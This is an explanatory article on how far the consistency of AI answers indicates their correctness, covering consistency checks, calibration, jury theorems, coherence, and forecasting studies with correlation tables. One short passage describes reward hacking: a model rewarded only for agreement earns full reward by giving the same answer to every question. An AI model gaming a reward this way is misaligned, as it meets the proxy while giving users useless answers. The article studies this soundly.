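# Consistency and correctness in AI answers, and what optimisation does to the link between them

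## What consistency and correctness mean for an AI system's answers

An AI system's answers are consistent to the degree that they agree with one another, and accurate to the degree that they match the truth. An evaluator needs to know the truth to measure accuracy, but can measure consistency from the answers alone. For example, a forecasting system might give an event a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not happening. These probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%, so an evaluator can tell that at least one of them is wrong before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a system that gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election.

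People most want consistency checks when they cannot tell whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far above human level. No human can tell whether its evaluation of a given position is right. But when there are no pawns and castling is not possible, rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. In about 0.6% of 200,000 artificial positions, it changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

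In other fields, the correct answer is unavailable for other reasons. A forecast about 2028 can't be checked yet, and a court that jails a suspect never learns whether he would have reoffended. In finance, confidentiality and compliance rules often keep the correct answers from the people who evaluate a system, as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) note in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*.

### Inconsistency proves an error, consistency alone proves nothing

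Fluri and colleagues describe a consistency check, in general terms, as a set of related questions and a relation that the true answers must satisfy. If a system's answers break the relation, at least one of them is false, but the check does not show which. For example, when a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, either number or both may be wrong.

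Answers can be consistent without being accurate at all. Chances of 50% and 60% pass the Argentina check, but so do 2% and 5%, or 90% and 95%, and these can't all be good forecasts for the same team. Perfect accuracy does require perfect consistency, as *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes in a study of how models answer one query in several languages.

For questions with a single right answer, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on accuracy. If a model's most frequent answer to a question makes up 60% of its replies, then at most 60% of its replies are right, because only one answer can be right. The share could be as low as zero, because the model might never give the right answer.

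If two probabilities are inconsistent, no one coherent picture of the world could have produced both. This does not show that either is false, because a probability is not true or false in the way that a date or a sum is, and a single outcome rarely refutes a forecast of 60%. The proof also holds only if the questions are related as assumed. If a rewording changes what the question asks, two different answers may both be right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge about 1,250 machine-written rewordings that had already passed automatic filters. The judges agreed that the two versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of questions, which is high but leaves room for a few false alarms.

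### Three kinds of consistency

In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research and found no common definition of consistency. Researchers tend to write their own definitions to suit the work at hand, and some of these contradict each other. Studies of the link between consistency and accuracy mostly use three kinds of test.

An evaluator can ask a model the same question many times, in the same words, and count how often it gives the same final answer. If a model is asked twenty times for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra seventeen times and Sydney three times, its agreement on that question is 85%. The most frequent answer, called the majority answer, can be wrong even when every run gives it. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that produce text by gradually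 removing noise from it, counted 78 questions on which a model settled firmly on a wrong answer. In 98.7% of these cases, all twenty runs gave that wrong answer.

The evaluator can also reword the question. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines consistency as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes in form but not in meaning. Fluri and colleagues asked the model whether the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports would fall below 50% by 2035, and then asked again in other words. The disagreement between rewordings mostly does not come from the randomness of repeated sampling. When Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times instead, chance variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements.

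Finally, the questions can differ in meaning but be logically related. The simplest pair is an event and its negation. Paleka and colleagues use ten relations, including the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. They measure a violation by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make against the forecaster. The relation need not involve probabilities. For example, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how a model applies a concept when it writes something with how it applies the concept when it evaluates.

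### Measuring accuracy

Where each question has one right answer, accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Probabilities need a finer measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the usual one, for grading weather forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

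Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the event in the opening example happens, the 60% forecast for it scores 0.16 and the 60% forecast for its negation scores 0.36. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing.

Calibration is a narrower virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if 80% of the events she gives an 80% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score is 0.21, and her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

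To compare consistency with accuracy, researchers usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together over a set of cases. At 1 the cases lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no linear trend. A correlation over thirty models measures whether more consistent models tend to be more accurate, while a correlation over a thousand answers from one model measures whether that model's more consistent answers tend to be more accurate.

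### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that consistency goes with correctness may mean that more consistent models are more accurate, that within one model the answers it repeats are right more often than the answers it varies, or that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models the multiple-choice questions of six standard tests, each in its original form and in five rewordings. They compared each model's accuracy with the share of questions on which its choice never changed. Among the larger models (those with at least 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation was 0.79. Among the smaller ones it was −0.51, so the models that changed their answers less tended,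 if anything, to be less accurate. The models are from the same generation as GPT-4o mini, so the negative correlation may not apply to current systems. But it shows that the sign of the correlation can depend on which models are in the sample.

The evidence linking consistency to correctness is stronger within a single model. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) names the idea that correct answers tend to cluster together, while incorrect ones are often more scattered. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using finance questions that they altered in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options or translating the text. They scored agreement from 0 to 1. About 6% of answers were wrong when agreement was at least 0.8, compared with about 34% when it was lower. Agreement was therefore a strong signal,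 but nearly nine in ten answers scored at least 0.8, so that group still contained 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%.

Consistency and correctness are associated partly because a model answers easy questions both consistently and correctly. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. On hard tasks, it found 61 cases of consistent behaviour, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct in substance and failed only on wording, but more than half of the 61 consistent cases were still wrong.

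Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. A system that stored its first reply to each question and always returned it would reach 100% agreement over repeated questions, but its accuracy would, on average, stay the same. Paleka and colleagues used a much less crude method, adjusting the forecasts of GPT-4o mini to fit its own forecasts on related questions. Consistency improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but accuracy did not reliably improve, even though the more consistent forecasters in their tests had tended to be more accurate. These findings are compatible, because greater coverage of a subject in training may well increase both agreement and accuracy. If so, increasing agreement alone does not change that coverage.

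### Two consistent and useless systems

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is the standard example of consistency without correctness. Its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, and it gives the same answer however a question is worded. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also passes a check on expected evidence, which requires the probability of an event to equal the weighted average of its probabilities given that some other event does or does not happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

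The forecaster still fails three of the ten checks, by the conditions that Paleka and colleagues list. One failure is on the rule for two events both happening, where multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25 but the forecaster says 0.5. More checks would therefore expose it, and Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of them is hard without a consistent model of the world. That seems right, but the model need not be accurate. A forecaster that invented a complete history of the next decade, and gave 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else, would pass all ten checks.

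*Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) describes a real model that was perfectly consistent but had not learned its task. The researchers trained ELECTRA-small, a small language model, on a standard collection of sentence pairs to decide whether two sentences mean the same, but it called every pair equivalent. Its verdict therefore never changed when they swapped the order of the sentences or replaced a colon in the labels with brackets, and it scored 100% on consistency. Its accuracy was 68.4%, which is the share of pairs that really are equivalent. A larger model, RoBERTa-large, reached 84.4% accuracy on the same task but kept its verdict only 93.9% of the time when the sentences were swapped, so ranking the two by consistency would put the less accurate model first.

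This may not be rare among weak models. In Lunardi and colleagues' results, the bottom six models have almost identical accuracies on each of the six tests, all between 22% and 27%. Each question has four options, so we would expect accuracies like these if each model picked the same option number every time.

### Sampling, training and proxies

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws stray from the most probable token. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it normally is, because it leads the model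 to produce tokens it would otherwise rarely produce.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a question in this way, a rule assigns each one a number (the reward), and an update to the parameters makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. If developers know the right answer, they can use a ground-truth reward, which is 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Otherwise, they can reward answers that match the model's own majority answer.

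A majority-vote reward of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Optimisation pressure is any process that pushes a system towards a higher score on a measure. Training applies a lot of it, but choosing the most consistent of ten systems or rewriting a prompt also applies some. Fluri and colleagues rewrote a prompt to instruct GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question first and then answer both together. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. Large disagreements between rewordings, which the instruction did not address, rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

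Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when the proxy rises in a way that does not serve the goal, or harms it. This does not require cunning, although the term suggests it. If a model is rewarded only for agreement, it can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. ELECTRA-small did this even without a reward for agreement.

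## Why answers that agree tend to be right

There are three mathematical reasons to expect agreement and correctness to go together, though a model can agree with itself perfectly and still be wrong. They come from the theory of voting, calibration and the laws of probability, and each depends on an assumption that may fail for a given model or question. Philosophers have debated a closely related problem about witnesses who tell the same story, and their results help explain when repeated answers from one model count as evidence.

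### Voting

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3 and gives each of ten wrong answers with probability 0.07. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time. In 100 samples, however, the right answer will appear about 30 times and each wrong answer about 7 times, so the most common answer is right more than 99.9% of the time. The right answer can be the most common with fewer than half of the samples because it only has to appear more often than each wrong answer.

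Now suppose that one wrong answer has probability 0.4, the right answer still has 0.3, and many other answers share the rest. A single sample is still right 30% of the time, but taking more samples makes a vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. A vote among 100 samples is right only about 10% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 is right less than once in 10,000.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic theory in 1785, for groups that choose between two options, such as convicting and acquitting. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the group's size and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority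 of 101 about 98% of the time.

Voters may not be independent even if they do not influence one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, they will tend to be wrong together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption would require the votes to have nothing in common except the fact of guilt or innocence. But jurors learn about that fact through the evidence they share.

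One way to restore independence is to compare only cases with the same shared influences. Among trials with the same evidence, the remaining differences between jurors may well be independent. But sometimes that evidence is misleading, and each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on juries describes this as a fundamental tension, because the conditions that make independence plausible make competence implausible. A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for misleading evidence, as long as it is no more common than equally helpful evidence. Under that theorem, even a very large jury is right only as often as the shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half of the times when it points neither way.

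Samples from a language model fit this account closely. For a given model and question, the samples are independent because each is a fresh random draw. Everything they have in common, including the training data and the wording of the question, affects them through the model's probabilities. A vote over enough samples is therefore right when the right answer is the most probable one, and wrong otherwise.

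Voting can lower accuracy even when a model's average accuracy is above 50%, because Condorcet's condition has to hold on each question separately. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and its probability of being right is 0.9 on 40 of them and 0.4 on the other 60. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a vote over many samples gets the 40 questions right and the 60 wrong, so voting lowers accuracy to 40%.

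Researchers often call majority voting over samples "self-consistency". Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, studied how many samples it needs. They treat the majority answer as an estimate of the model's most probable answer, and they propose a rule for when to stop sampling. Under this rule, sampling continues until the leading answer is reliably ahead of the runner-up and also ahead of all the remaining answers combined. The expected number of samples is roughly

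*N* ≈ 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × ln(1/*ε*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers and *ε* is the accepted risk of picking the wrong leader. At a risk of 5%, an answer with probability 0.6 and a runner-up with 0.2 need about 30 samples. With 0.4 against 0.3, the number rises to about 420.

If the answer with probability 0.4 in the example above is wrong, those 420 samples will certify a wrong answer. The certificate guarantees, at the chosen level of risk, only that the majority answer is the one the model is most likely to give. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan at one point describe their goal as getting the vote to return the correct answer, but their proofs do not cover that. They defend the most probable answer as the best choice when no outside check is available. This is true if one takes the model's own probabilities at face value, and whether one should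 depends on how well calibrated the model is.

### Calibration

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two samples agree if both give the first answer, both the second or both the third, so the chance of agreement is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

The chance that one sample is right depends on which answer is right. But if the model is calibrated, over many questions like this one, the answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are right 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. A sample gives the first answer 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, and so on for the others, so its overall chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.54 again.

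The same holds for any number of answers. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a certain answer, then for each question

chance that two samples agree = sum over answers of *p* × *p*

chance that one sample is right = sum over answers of *p* × (chance that this answer is right)

For a calibrated model, the chance in brackets is *p* on average, so the two lines are equal over many questions. An evaluator can then work out the model's accuracy from its agreement rate without knowing any correct answers.

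A model does not have to be good for its rate of agreement to match its accuracy. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, a calibrated forecaster might announce "rain" at random on 30% of mornings. Two such announcements for the same day would agree 58% of the time, and each would be right 58% of the time. A calibrated system that always gave the same answer when asked the same question would always have to be right, so any system that is consistently wrong must be badly calibrated.

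In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved the result for networks that differ only through randomness in training, and noted that it also holds for answers sampled from one calibrated network. They also proved that if calibration is imperfect, the error rate and the disagreement rate differ by at most a certain measure of the miscalibration.

To test the idea, researchers trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Two networks that are each wrong on a third of the photographs could disagree on as few as none of them or as many as two thirds. When the researchers gave the two networks different training data and different starting points, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When they changed only the order of the training data, the average error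 was 33.5% and the average disagreement was 30.2%. The networks with more in common disagreed at a slightly lower rate than their error rate, as we would expect if they shared more of their errors.

Jiang and colleagues report that the error and disagreement rates roughly match across all the photographs, but not on each one. On many photographs the networks disagree more often than they err, on many others they err more often than they disagree, and the differences roughly cancel. This rules out a simpler explanation for the match, that every photograph is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that each one guesses at random, because the two rates would then be equal on each photograph. Calibration explains why the differences cancel, although the proof does not explain why the networks are calibrated.

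In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) gave a shorter proof and objected that the method is circular. An evaluator needs the right answers to check whether a model is calibrated on new questions, and if she had them she could measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data resemble the training data.

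The assumption can fail badly. In an example from Kirsch and Gal, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, but the model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Two samples then agree 68% of the time, but a single sample is right only 38% of the time. Calibration on the model's most probable answer is also not enough, because the sum includes the less probable answers too.

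Kirsch and Gal then measured calibration in a group of 25 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included photographs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on a collection that mixed in photographs from another source. The assumption was therefore weakest where an evaluator would most want to rely on it. The error rate still rose almost in a straight line with the disagreement rate, and the gap between them levelled off. The link between agreement and accuracy thus held up better in these tests than the theory behind it, and Kirsch and Gal conclude that the proposed measures of calibration do not explain the link.

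The derivation still holds when all the samples come from one language model, because it only needs them to be independent for a given question. But single networks are usually overconfident, as Jiang and colleagues point out, while groups of separately trained networks tend to be well calibrated. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with probability 0.9, but on questions like this the favoured answer is right only 60% of the time. Two samples will then agree 82% of the time, but a single sample will be right only 58% of the time.

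### Coherent forecasts

When the answers are probabilities for related events, a theorem connects consistency with the Brier score. Forecasts are coherent if, taken together, they break no law of probability. As *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti described two penalties for incoherence. The first is that a forecaster who accepts bets at incoherent odds can end up with bets that together lose money whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues base their measure of violation on this idea. The second is that for any incoherent set of forecasts, another set has a lower total squared error whatever happens.

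*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result from squared error to every continuous "proper" scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she announces the probability she believes. A forecaster who believes in a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 if she says 60%, and a slightly worse 0.2425 if she says 65%. If the penalty were the distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so she would have a reason to exaggerate.

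Their theorem shows that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) later showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for this result.

The forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation is a simple case. The table compares her total squared error over both forecasts with the totals for two coherent alternatives.

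| Forecasts for the event and its negation | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving to 50% and 50% reduces her total squared error whether or not the event happens. Her two forecasts form a point on a graph, with the forecast for the event on one axis and the forecast for its negation on the other. The only possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the move reduces the error by the square of its length, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Predd and colleagues use the same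 construction for larger sets of events, with a more general notion of distance for other scoring rules.

The guaranteed improvement is small. Her Brier score, which is half the total, falls only from 0.26 to 0.25. The system in the Argentina example gave 50% for winning the World Cup and 40% for surviving the group stage. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. Moving to it would lower the total squared error by 0.105 if Argentina survived the group stage but did not win, and by only 0.005 if Argentina won the tournament or went out in the group stage.

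The theorem also does not imply that every coherent forecast is an improvement. In the table, the forecast of 90% and 10% is far better than the original if the event happens and about three times as bad if it does not. It scores better on average only if the event has at least a 69% chance of happening. A forecast of 10% and 90% would be equally coherent, and the original pair of numbers gives the forecaster no basis for choosing between the two. Even the forecaster with the invented history has no rival who beats her in every outcome, because she would get a perfect score if that history came true.

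The theorem applies whether the forecasts come from one model or several, because it concerns only the numbers and the outcomes. But it gives only a weak reason to expect consistent forecasters to be accurate, since mild incoherence reduces accuracy only slightly. If more consistent forecasters turn out to be much more accurate, most of the difference probably has another cause, such as better information.

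### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have asked whether coherence is a reason to think a set of beliefs is true. Coherent here means that the beliefs support or agree with one another, which requires more than obeying the laws of probability. An old objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs there may be an equally coherent set that contradicts it, just as two invented histories can each be coherent but contradict each other.

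The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the recent work to a passage that C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be weak evidence by itself. But there are so many possible false stories that witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one, so when their reports agree, the story is probably true.

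For example, suppose that one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime, and that each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it is 10%. If two witnesses independently name him, it is 55%, and if three do, it is 93%. Agreement between witnesses can be strong evidence even if each is wrong most of the time, as long as their errors are scattered. The same effect occurs in a vote where the right answer has probability 0.3 and ten wrong answers have 0.07 each.

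Lewis held that each witness must have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that a high degree of agreement among independent witnesses is enough to establish their story, even if none of them is credible alone. His claim is false in the standard probabilistic setting. Michael Huemer argued against it in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

The proof assumes that the reports are independent once we fix whether the story is true, meaning that one witness's report does not affect the chance of another's. It also assumes that each report alone leaves the probability of the story unchanged. It follows that the two reports together also leave it unchanged. Each independent report multiplies the odds of the story by a factor, which is 1 for a worthless report, so any number of worthless reports leaves the odds unchanged. In the example, witnesses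 who picked suspects blindly would name the culprit 1% of the time, and John's probability of guilt would stay at 1% even if three of them named him.

If each report raises the probability a little and the reports are independent in this sense, then together they raise it more than either does alone. Agreement can therefore make reports more credible only if they already have some credibility individually. Some philosophers disagree. Huemer, for example, now rejects his own earlier argument and prefers different definitions of independence and of a worthless report, under which agreement between worthless reports can raise the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence points out that he has shown only that this is possible under his definitions, not that it follows from them, and regards the original definitions as much better established.

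Lewis's reasoning also implies that some agreements are stronger evidence than others. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability they would have if they were independent. Two witnesses who name the same one of 100 equally likely suspects score 100, while two who both answer "yes" to a question where "yes" and "no" are equally likely score 2. By this reasoning, two samples from a model that agree on a six-digit number should be better evidence than two that agree on "yes", as long as nothing steers them towards the same wrong number.

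A more coherent story is not always a more probable one. Suppose a detective believes that John was at the crime scene and owns a gun of the type the robber used. If she adds that John deposited a large sum the next day, the story becomes more coherent. But the whole story cannot become more probable, because it now includes another claim that might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence also reports impossibility results that cast doubt on whether anyone can define coherence so that it is a general sign of truth.

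### One witness, asked many times

Twenty samples from one model are more like one witness answering the same question twenty times than like twenty witnesses. The samples are independent given the model's probabilities for that question, but the proof about witnesses requires them to be independent given the truth. They are not, because if the first sample is wrong, the model is more likely to have a systematic error on this question, and the next sample is more likely to repeat it.

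Repetition can still be informative, up to a point. Imagine a model that always gives the right answer on 60% of questions. On another 30% it guesses among so many possible answers that two samples almost never match, and on the remaining 10% it always gives the same wrong answer. A single sample is right about 60% of the time. Two samples agree on about 70% of questions, and the shared answer is right on 86% of those. The second sample is useful because it identifies the questions on which the model is guessing.

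Samples after the second add almost nothing. Even when twenty samples agree, the answer is right only 86% of the time. If the samples were independent, each right 60% of the time, and their errors were widely scattered, two matching answers would almost certainly be right.

This model is also miscalibrated, since the answers it gives with probability 1 are right only 86% of the time. Its agreement rate of 70% is higher than its accuracy of 60% because it always repeats the same mistake on 10% of questions. Further sampling can't separate those questions from the ones it always gets right.

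## Forecasting: consistency scores compared with accuracy, before and after repair

Forecasting is a good field for comparing consistency with accuracy. We can grade a forecast, but only once we know whether the event happened.

Fluri and colleagues, who proposed consistency checks for systems that humans cannot grade, found that some of GPT-4's forecasts for sports records got worse from one year to a later one, which is impossible for a record. They did not compare forecasters' consistency with their accuracy, but their chess tests suggest that the two may be linked. When they let Leela Chess Zero search eight times as many positions before each evaluation, which makes it a stronger player, its consistency failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. However, consistency on one check did not reliably carry over to others, as their prompt about negations made GPT-4 less consistent across rewordings.

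Paleka and colleagues used such checks to score a range of forecasters and compared the scores with real outcomes. They then tried to make one forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent.

### Measuring inconsistency as a betting profit

Paleka and colleagues treat a set of forecasts as prices in a betting market, where a market maker adjusts the prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. If the forecasts are inconsistent, she can choose new prices that earn her a profit whatever happens (arbitrage). They measure inconsistency by the largest profit she can guarantee.

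Take the forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. The trader moves both prices to 50%. If the event happens, she loses 0.18 on the event and gains 0.22 on its negation. If it does not happen, she gains 0.22 on the event and loses 0.18 on its negation. She earns about 0.04 either way. In general, if the forecasts are *a* for an event and *b* for its negation,

guaranteed profit = −2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

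If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, each square root is about 0.49, their sum is about 0.98, and the profit is 0.041. The researchers count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the profit is 0.057. This seems right, because a forecast of 89% for the event implies an 11% chance of its negation, eleven times the 1% the forecaster gave it.

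The trader's new prices are a coherent set of forecasts. They score better than the original set in every outcome, as we would expect from the dominance theorem, although the score here is logarithmic rather than squared error.

A forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world many times will be slightly inconsistent by chance, so Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure that compares each violation with the random error such a forecaster would show. This measure has a similar tolerance, so forecasts of 50% and 59% for an event and its negation just pass.

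### Ten checks compared with the Brier score

The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers used GPT-4o to combine the questions into related sets, such as "A", "B" and "both A and B". They used other model calls to select combinations that someone might plausibly ask about and to reject sets whose questions lacked the intended relation.

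The forecasters were versions of eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Most models had two versions, one that gave only a number and one that reasoned first. Nearly all the forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, with each question asked separately. The researchers excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because very poor forecasters could have inflated the correlation. That left 14 forecasters on the questions from the sites and 12 on the news questions.

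The table shows the correlation between the size of a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. "Profit" is the betting measure, and "noise" is the measure based on random error.

| Check | Sites, profit | Sites, noise | News, profit | News, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
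| Paraphrase: P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence: P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| And-or: P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| And: P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Or: P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
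| But: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence: P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

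For all ten checks together, the correlation between consistency and accuracy ranges from 0.49 to 0.85. The conditional check has the highest correlation, 0.92, on the questions from the sites. On the news questions, the negation check has a correlation of −0.36, so the forecasters that were more consistent on negation were, if anything, less accurate.

These numbers are rough because there are so few forecasters. If we treat the 12 forecasters on the news questions as independent, a 95% confidence interval around −0.36 runs from about −0.77 to 0.27, so the true correlation could well be zero or mildly positive. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for single checks, so chance probably inflated it. But the conditional check's correlation was at least 0.69 in the other three columns too, which makes it the most dependable of the ten checks.

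One plausible reason is that a model can pass the negation check by noticing that a question is negated and subtracting its estimate for the original question from 100%. To pass the conditional check, it needs a sensible view of how two events are related, which also helps with forecasting. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which check is used. On the news questions, o1-mini failed the negation check more often than GPT-4o mini (52% of cases against 43%) but failed the conditional check less often (66% against 88%).

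Paleka and colleagues point out that better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would explain part of the correlation. For comparison, they measured how error rates on the college-level questions of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier score. The correlation was 0.55 on the questions from the sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The consistency scores for all ten checks correlated more strongly with the Brier score on both sets, so they probably carry some information about forecasting that a general test does not.

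The comparison is inconclusive because a single test is a crude measure of ability, and the MMLU scores were only approximate for some forecasters. A Brier score also depends on how recent a model's training data are, so a stronger model with older data may look worse than a weaker one with newer data. The researchers warn that they tested only a few forecasters and that later ones may not follow the same pattern.

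### Incoherence in forecasts of stock returns

In 2026, two studies repeated the comparison on newer models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. Their version of the measure keeps prices fixed and limits the total stake to one unit. If a model gives a 60% chance both to an event happening and to it not happening, the bettor stakes half a unit against each forecast and is sure to earn 0.1.

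This profit equals the smallest distance such that moving each forecast by no more than that distance can make the whole set coherent. Here, moving both forecasts by ten points is enough. The method also tests at once every implication of the probability laws for a given set of events, while each of Paleka and colleagues' checks tests a single rule.

The researchers gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 events in all, each in a separate session. They did this for 100 stock-date pairs.

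The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked in largely the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

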